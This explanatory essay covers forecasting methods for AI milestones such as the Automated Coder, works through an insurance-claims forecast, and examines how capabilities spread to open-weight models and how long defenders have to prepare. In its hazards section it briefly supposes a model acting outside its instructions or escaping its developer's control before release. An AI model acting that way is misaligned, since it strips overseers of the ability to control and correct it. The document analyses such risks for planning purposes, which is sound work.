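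Some disagreement remains after all this. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, according to an earlier AI Futures Project note, the biggest difference between Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, apart from the model's parameters, is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it is slower.

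### Three routes to automated coding

The project's model forecasts effective compute and calculates when it will reach the amount that an Automated Coder needs. Nobody can measure that amount, so the forecasters estimate it in three ways, from time horizon, revenue and uplift.

To use time horizon, they choose a task length that would amount to full automation and work out how much effective compute a model needs to reach it. This was the only method until August, and its dates were unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The threshold also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster who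 set the threshold at one year and measured only such tasks might conclude that coding was already automated.

The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve to the leading developer's revenue as a function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Because the forecast ties revenue to capability instead of to dates, it can slow down if data-centre construction does. But the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold yearly growth in revenue, while the forecasters expected five- to sevenfold.

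Their caution seems right, because the industry's total can grow faster without any company speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. If two companies of equal size grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, roughly the rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined total grows 6.75-fold. Once the faster-growing company makes up 80% of the total, the total grows 8.7-fold a year.

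Uplift needs the least machinery. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady pace:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the event − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 (no uplift) from each figure leaves growth from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. These take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because automation speeds up research. Kokotajlo's weighted combination of all three methods had a median of about December 2027.

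The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they think its threshold is clearer and that uplift minus 1 follows effective compute more regularly than time horizon does. The claim about the threshold holds up in one respect, since replacing the Automated Coder uplift of 20 with the full model's figure of 32 delays the date by less than four months. The present level of uplift affects the date far more.

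| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's second trial | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High estimate from the same trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The growth rate is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling time of two months. The forecasters adjusted this to 3.5 months because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues' judgment.

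A reader of the August update raised the deeper objection that a speed-up is little evidence of whether AI can work without people. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and engineers do the rest, uplift is 1 / 0.05, or 20, but without the engineers the company would finish nothing. The full model partly answers this objection because it represents the spread of task difficulty and requires AI to cover all of it. Uplift is still the closest of the three measures to the event. But its starting point is unknown, just as the threshold for time horizon is, so uplift deserves only a little more weight than time horizon until someone measures it better.

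### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The forecasters had tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output first. The more serious problem is that all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so if compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates are too early.

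The trends would be related even without a shared model. More compute raises test scores, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. If two forecasts each have a variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose two forecasts each have a standard error of two years, so the variance, σ², is 4. If their errors are independent, the average of the two dates has a variance of 2 and a standard error of 1.4 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 3.6 and the standard error is 1.9 years, so adding the second forecast barely reduces the error. Correlation also makes agreement less surprising. If the errors are normally distributed and neither forecast is biased, two independent forecasts fall within a year of each other 28% of the time, compared with 57% for two with a correlation of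 0.8.

Averaging suits two noisy measurements of the same quantity. When one of the trends may be the wrong one to use, it is safer to use a mixture, in which the forecaster gives each trend a probability of being the right guide and keeps the full spread of dates. Suppose one trend gives 2028 and another 2032, each with a standard error of two years. Averaging them as if they were independent gives 2030 with an error of 1.4 years, but an equal mixture has an error of 2.8 years. The AI Futures Project uses a mixture, and two of its members widened the result further. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Lifland moved the date later to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had with an earlier version whose output now looks too early.

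The November update shows that several methods can agree yet add little evidence, because they share data. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated AI's judgment in choosing research directions, the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, and the uplift gained per index point. Each trend gave a date in the second half of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. But these methods rely heavily on data from one company and on METR's estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

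The project also filtered its August model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, and got a median of February 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, so either the model was badly wrong or the 1.7 estimate is too high. Filtering on exactly 1.7 assumes the estimate is not too high, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3.

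Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers growth in experimental compute as another explanation, since METR ruled out training compute as a major cause but not compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could speed up progress 1.24-fold. AI and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.6 in the doubling.

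The dispute is about how much faster AI makes researchers work. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Since new methods depend about equally on labour and experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold once ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. Tadepalli finds even sevenfold implausible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to have current models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The total speed-up from AI is larger, because the survey didn't compare current models with having no AI.

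The true figure is probably between those extremes. METR's report is a good reason to choose an earlier date, but agreement among the project's methods isn't enough to justify a narrow range. Mowshowitz's estimate of somewhat under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 seems more reasonable than the project's. Tadepalli points out that the report also doesn't cover how quickly such a system would lead to AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be scarce.

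### A forecast from start to finish

This forecast addresses the first of the five insurance questions, whether any developer's model passes the claims test by the end of 2030. It starts on 5 December 2026 and uses the trends in effective compute and time horizon. It leaves out revenue and adoption because they are too remote from a laboratory result. The threshold ranges and weights are invented for illustration, while the growth rates come from the trends examined earlier.

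In the model, the required effective compute is 1,000 times today's level, with a range from 10 to 100,000 times. The central growth rate is 15-fold a year, combining fivefold growth in training compute with threefold growth in efficiency. The slow rate is 7.5-fold, if training compute grows only as fast as chip sales. The fast rate is 30-fold, based on the sixfold efficiency estimate from benchmarks.

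The horizon threshold takes more work. A claim takes 30 minutes by hand, and staff decide 98% correctly. If METR's curve has a slope of 0.6 (also illustrative), the 98% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by

ln(0.98 / 0.02) / 0.6 = 6.5 halvings, or a factor of 90

A 98% horizon of 30 minutes therefore requires a 50% horizon of 45 hours, which would be enough if claims were as easy for AI as METR's software tasks. Multiplying by 16 to allow for messier work raises the requirement to 720 hours, and a range of 2 to 128 for that factor gives 90 to 5,750 hours. The 50% horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, or every 2.9 months in the fast case and every 7 months in the slow case.

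| Threshold | Slow growth | Central growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's effective compute | January 2028 | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| 1,000 times | May 2030 | June 2029 | December 2028 |
| 100,000 times | August 2032 | March 2031 | April 2030 |
| Time horizon of 90 hours | August 2027 | April 2027 | March 2027 |
| 720 hours | May 2029 | March 2028 | December 2027 |
| 5,750 hours | February 2031 | January 2029 | September 2028 |

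To turn these dates into probabilities, the forecaster treats each range as an 80% interval and gives its low, middle and high values weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, a common shortcut. If threshold and growth are independent, their weights can be multiplied. For each trend, the date based on both middle values gets 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and each date based on two extreme values gets 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Sorting the dates and adding up the weights gives a median of June 2029 for effective compute, with an 80% range from October 2027 to March 2031. For time horizon, the median is March 2028, with an 80% range from April 2027 to May 2029.

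The forecaster gives time horizon 60% of the weight, because it measures what models can do, and effective compute 40%. The mixture has a median of September 2028, an 80% range from April 2027 to February 2031, and an 86% chance of a pass by the end of 2030. Both trends could still be poor guides to insurance claims. If the forecaster puts a 15% chance on that and assumes no pass by the end of 2030 in that case, the chance of a pass falls to 0.85 × 86%, or 73%.

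To find the most important assumption, the forecaster moves each one across its range while holding the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Range | Shift in that trend's date | Shift in the weighted average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed | 10 to 100,000 times today's | 41 months | 16 months |
| Time horizon needed | 90 to 5,750 hours | 22 months | 13 months |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.9 to 7 months | 17 months | 10 months |
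| Growth of effective compute | 7.5- to 30-fold a year | 17 months | 7 months |
| Weight on time horizon | 40% to 80% | Not applicable | 6 months |

The two thresholds matter most, so running today's models on a few hundred claims would help more than better growth estimates. The results would show how far the models are from 98%, and repeating the test with each new release would produce a trend that directly tracks the event being forecast.

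### Checking someone else's forecast

These questions apply to any published date:

- What exactly has to happen, what evidence will settle it, and does the date assume that nobody deliberately slows development?
- What level must the trend reach, and how far does the date move if that level is ten times higher?
- Did somebody measure the trend's present value, or is it a guess or a survey answer?
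- Does the range of dates include uncertainty about the threshold, or only about the growth rate?
- If several methods agree, which data, assumptions and people do they share, and did the forecaster see the results before choosing the inputs?
- Did the forecaster average the dates or mix them, and with what weights?
- Which input moves the date most, and what is the evidence for it?
- How did the same forecaster's last range turn out, and did the event or its definition change in between?
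- What observation would make the forecaster switch to another trend? A useful answer has a number and a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI completes multiweek software projects by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In the insurance forecast, if a model reaches a 720-hour horizon and still makes five times as many mistakes as the staff, the forecaster should stop relying on time horizon and extrapolate scores on the claims test.

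## Planning for the gap between capability and use

The median forecast for passing the claims test in a laboratory is September 2028. But an insurer worried about forged claims needs to know when fraudsters will have a capable model, and a trade union needs to know when insurers will stop replacing staff who leave. Those dates can be years apart, and the people preparing for them should watch different trends.

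### Which event brings which hazard

Some hazards can arise before a model is widely used. While its developer is still the only user, a model can act outside its instructions or speed up research so much that people can't check the results in time. Misuse requires a few people who mean harm to have access to a capable model without safeguards that would stop them. For job loss to occur, thousands of employers must reorganise their work. Defence fails if too many organisations act too slowly, so a planner also has to forecast how fast hospitals, banks and insurers will change their systems.

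| Hazard | What has to happen first | Trend to watch | Poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a developer | One laboratory has the capability | Test results of unreleased models; uplift in the developer's research | Adoption rates |
| Misuse by small groups | A few people get a capable model without safeguards | Open-weight models' scores on the dangerous task; the price of running them | Revenue |
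| Job loss | Most employers let AI finish the work | Share of work completed without human review; employment by occupation | Record benchmark scores |
| Defences that come too late | Many organisations change their systems | Share of organisations that have made the change | The date when a fix came out |

Outsiders can rarely see the results of unreleased models, so to forecast hazards inside a laboratory they may have to rely on the developer's total compute. This indicates which developers have the resources to build more capable models, but outsiders can't use it to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

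### How a capability spreads

Better methods let more developers reach a given level of performance and let every developer reach a higher level with the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They illustrate both with three developers with large, medium and small budgets. The largest reaches a new capability first, and by the time the smallest reaches it, the other two are well past it.

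Suppose a small developer can afford a hundredth of the leader's compute and its budget stays flat. If efficiency triples each year and chips improve 1.49-fold, its effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, so it matches today's leading model after ln 100 / ln 4.5 ≈ 3.1 years. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, by then it will be about 4,000 times its present level. Access to today's capabilities widens even as the gap between the two developers grows. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers, which have the first chance to warn everyone else.

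Most users get a capability much sooner than this, because they never train anything. One well-funded developer publishes its weights and others download them.

### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) scored at least as high on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so estimates made on release day show it at its smallest.

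Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index in the first five months of 2026. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and leniently counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate gives a lag of six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual 14 points a year. The longer figures seem more suitable for deciding when a capability has spread.

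Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because the developers of these models seem to train harder for those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are private, and finds that open models lag clearly further behind on the private ones. For misuse, the lag on the dangerous task matters more than the lag on any general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on computer security, using short tasks and simulated attacks with many steps. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the lag, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index and put a newer model's lag near the top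 of AISI's new range.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by task length and suggests that it may be shrinking. It finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by 5.5/3.9 − 1, or about 0.41 months, every month, and the current 4.4-month lag would close in less than a year. But METR's November estimate is that task length at the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, in which case open-weight models would be improving no faster than closed ones.

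| Measure | Lag | When measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General index, best US open-weight model | 6 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Task length | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
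| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Computer security tests | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Computer security index | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

Six months is a reasonable planning figure, with a range from three to ten. All these estimates start from the closed model's public release. If its developer used it privately for two months before that, the time from first existence to free download is two months longer.

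People have to wait somewhat longer to run a comparable model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months before. It warned that the real lag may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. If a laboratory passes the claims test in September 2028, a version for cheap hardware would follow in 2029 at the earliest.

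The price of a fixed capability also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and late 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the amount of text each model processed on the benchmark by the lowest market price. On science and mathematics questions, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 now would cost between $100 and $400 in two years. A single average can mislead, though, because the cost on the science questions fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the benchmarks on the latest models stayed level or rose, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

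These price trends matter most for job loss. Whether a model costs $5 or 50 cents per claim matters to an insurer that uses it to process millions of claims, but not to a criminal who needs it to succeed only once.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this lag, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

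Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Frontier rules can concentrate on the few developers with the biggest computing clusters, but rules about a fixed capability have to cover more people every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Trying to keep such a capability scarce forever would be intrusive and still fail, so Toner would use the buffer to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

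Developers can lengthen the buffer for defenders by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by giving a clear warning before any model has the capability. If open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, defenders who wait for a demonstration at the frontier have six months to prepare. A reliable forecast 18 months before the demonstration gives them 24. Few developers could delay a release by 18 months, so better forecasts may be the easier way to gain time. The forecast has to be specific enough to act on, because a water company can't work out which equipment to replace from a warning that models will be "much better at computer security".

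A fixed-length buffer also becomes more valuable in one respect when AI improves quickly. If task length doubles every 3.6 months and open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, closed models can handle tasks about three times as long. At the old seven-month doubling rate, the ratio would be 1.8. Defenders with access to the best models therefore have a larger technical lead, but they still have only six months to get anything approved, paid for and installed.

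Toner doubts that this strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years of each other. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. The strategy also offers little protection against a model escaping its developer's control, since that can happen before the model is widely available.

### The case that slow diffusion leaves time

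Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about the time available. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months. Products take longer because developers have to make them reliable in real settings, and organisations then have to change their procedures, training and rules. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and professionals slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. In their view, governments would have time to respond to problems as they appeared, and could concentrate on making society resilient.

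The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related argument about the effort more drastic action would take, using nuclear weapons as an example. Controlling them has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but copying model weights requires no comparable material.

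Critics reply that people took up chatbots far faster than electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within about a year of its launch, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion in September 2026. This shows that adoption can be quick when a product needs no new equipment and no employer's permission. But the number of users doesn't show how much work they hand over, and executives in the four-country survey described earlier used AI for only 1.5 hours a week. On job loss, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is still stronger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises a similar view from two of its researchers, who expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, which could take years or decades.

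The same review warns that any capability at the frontier will probably be available to everyone, without restrictions, in under a year. Slow adoption by organisations worsens harms that need few users, because a fraud ring can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while an insurer has to test its new fraud checks, train staff and satisfy a regulator. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly contrasts ransomware crews, which change tactics in a week, with hospitals, which can't. Open-weight models also help some defenders, such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which used one to help protect itself during a breach. But Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could put the model to work at once, and most hospitals and insurers don't.

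### Two emergencies in late 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws through audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act faster than the sites' operators. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reports of successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but none of mass exploitation.

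A small group could write the fixes, but a very large number of operators had to install them. Limiting access gave organisations that couldn't update immediately more time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that other serious disclosures that month, including one at the software company GitLab, strained emergency responders. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing things, but expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. Five days without mass attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many sites had installed the fixes, which is the number a planner needs.

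The time available after a fix may also be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which a downloadable model worked out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For flaws like these, the buffer is the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which doesn't depend on the six-month lag between closed and open-weight models.

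The cryptography disclosures of December 2026 involved much longer timescales. Early that month, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Both AI companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

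They could do so because the replacement already existed. The US standards agency NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Britain's official guidance, issued in 2025, gave organisations until 2035 to complete the change. The two companies said their findings don't affect the new US standards, so eight years of preparing for quantum computers helped against a different threat. If standards work had started only in December 2026 and taken as long, organisations would have had nothing to switch to until 2034.

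The dates in these plans depended largely on expectations about quantum hardware, so a planner who watched only that trend would have had no warning of weaknesses that AI found through mathematics.

Protecting secrets requires starting earlier, because somebody can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption fails. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed adding the years that data must stay secret to the years that switching to new encryption will take, then comparing the total with the years until the current encryption breaks. An insurer that must keep medical files private for ten years and needs three years to switch has to start 13 years before the encryption breaks to protect everything it sends.

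### Calculating the latest start

For most other preparations the calculation is

latest start = early estimate of arrival − preparation time

A model that judges claims as well as experienced staff could also help a fraudster write false claims that pass. Suppose that insurers want a shared service that confirms every repair bill with the garage or builder named on it, and that the service takes 18 months to set up. (This figure and the costs below are invented.) The forecast for the claims test gave a 10% chance that a model would pass in the laboratory by April 2027 and an even chance by September 2028. If an open-weight model takes another six months to catch up, there is a 10% chance that fraudsters could have one by October 2027 and an even chance by March 2029.

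| Date used for planning | Fraudsters have a capable model | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | October 2027 | April 2026 |
| Median | March 2029 | September 2027 |

Insurers that plan from the median date can wait another nine months before starting, but any that plan from the 10% date should have started eight months ago.

The right date to have the service ready depends on the cost of being early compared with the cost of being late. Suppose that running the service before anyone needs it costs $4 million a month, and that each month without it after fraudsters have the model costs a net $36 million. If p is the probability that the model arrives before the service is ready, having the service ready a month sooner saves about 36p and costs 4 × (1 − p), in millions of dollars. These amounts are equal when p is 4/40, or 10%, so the right date is the one by which the model has a 10%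 chance of having arrived. The median arrival date would be right only if being a month early cost as much as being a month late.

Insurers can no longer start in April 2026, but they can compare starting now with waiting until September 2027. If they start now, the service will be ready in June 2028, with a 26% chance of being late. Averaged over all the dates in the forecast, waiting nine months adds 3.9 months of unprotected losses, which cost $140 million. It also avoids 5.1 months of running the service too early, which saves $20 million. Allowing for the 15% chance that the trends are poor guides to claims would cut the added losses by 15%, but starting now would still be cheaper.

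The insurers can commit the budget in stages. If the first ten months are spent on legal agreements and a common format for bills, they can do that cheap work now and decide on the expensive part in October 2027. They would then have ten more months of test results, and the service would not be delayed.

For job loss, the harm from acting too early is closer to the harm from acting too late. A government that retrains claims handlers too soon wastes money and may push people out of jobs that would have lasted for years. It therefore makes sense to plan for a date nearer the median, and to forecast when AI will be in routine use, which may be much later than when it first passes a laboratory test.

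Some preparations take longer than any likely gap between capability and use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the tools for checking whether countries keep international AI agreements would need years of research. One of the more promising tools, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip, could take up to two years to design and test before anyone fitted it to existing chips. Governments that may want such an agreement therefore have to pay for developing the tools before they know whether they will sign one.

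### Choosing a trigger

Many plans start the response when a measurement reaches a set level, called a trigger, instead of on a set date. The trigger must leave enough time to prepare. The insurance forecast's central estimate is that models can settle claims when their 50% time horizon reaches 720 hours. Fraudsters get the ability six months later and the service takes 18 months to deliver, so work must start a year before the horizon reaches 720 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a year is 3.3 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 71 hours. At one doubling every 2.9 months, the trigger would be 41 hours, roughly where models are now.

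Legal triggers often use training compute, because regulators can measure it before a model is on sale. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, the original GPT-4 is above that threshold, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and scores 126 on the capability index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 but is below the threshold, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, but only after someone notices the problem. Scher and Thiergart add that developers could spread a forbidden training run over many small sites, and that later training and heavy use of a finished model may come to matter more than the initial run.

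Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the few developers that might reach a new capability first. They are much worse at keeping a fixed level of capability from spreading, as Toner's distinction implies.

Company safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are closer to the hazard but harder to measure. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic was too imprecise to determine whether the company had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A test can also saturate just when its results matter. And a company's framework binds only that company. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk so far don't cover open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested one such model, GLM-5.2, and judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model on computer security at its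 release, though well behind the best closed American models. Such a test can warn defenders, but if it finds a dangerous capability in a model that is already public, nobody can withdraw the copies.

Adoption triggers suit job loss but not fraud, because fraudsters don't answer surveys. Even for job loss, they can misfire. Suppose a law had promised extra money for retraining once 15% of US firms used AI. The Census Bureau's new question in November 2025 would have pushed its figure past that level and released the money without any change in the labour market. A trigger could also miss a real change, because the share of firms using AI could stay level while a few large insurers automated most of their claims. A trigger for claims handlers should therefore count claims settled without review.

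Each trigger therefore needs a regular check against the harm it is supposed to precede. The insurers should run new open-weight models on the claims test every few months and count the forged bills that get through. They should also set a fallback date in case the measure stops working. For example, they could agree to begin when the time horizon reaches 71 hours or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first.
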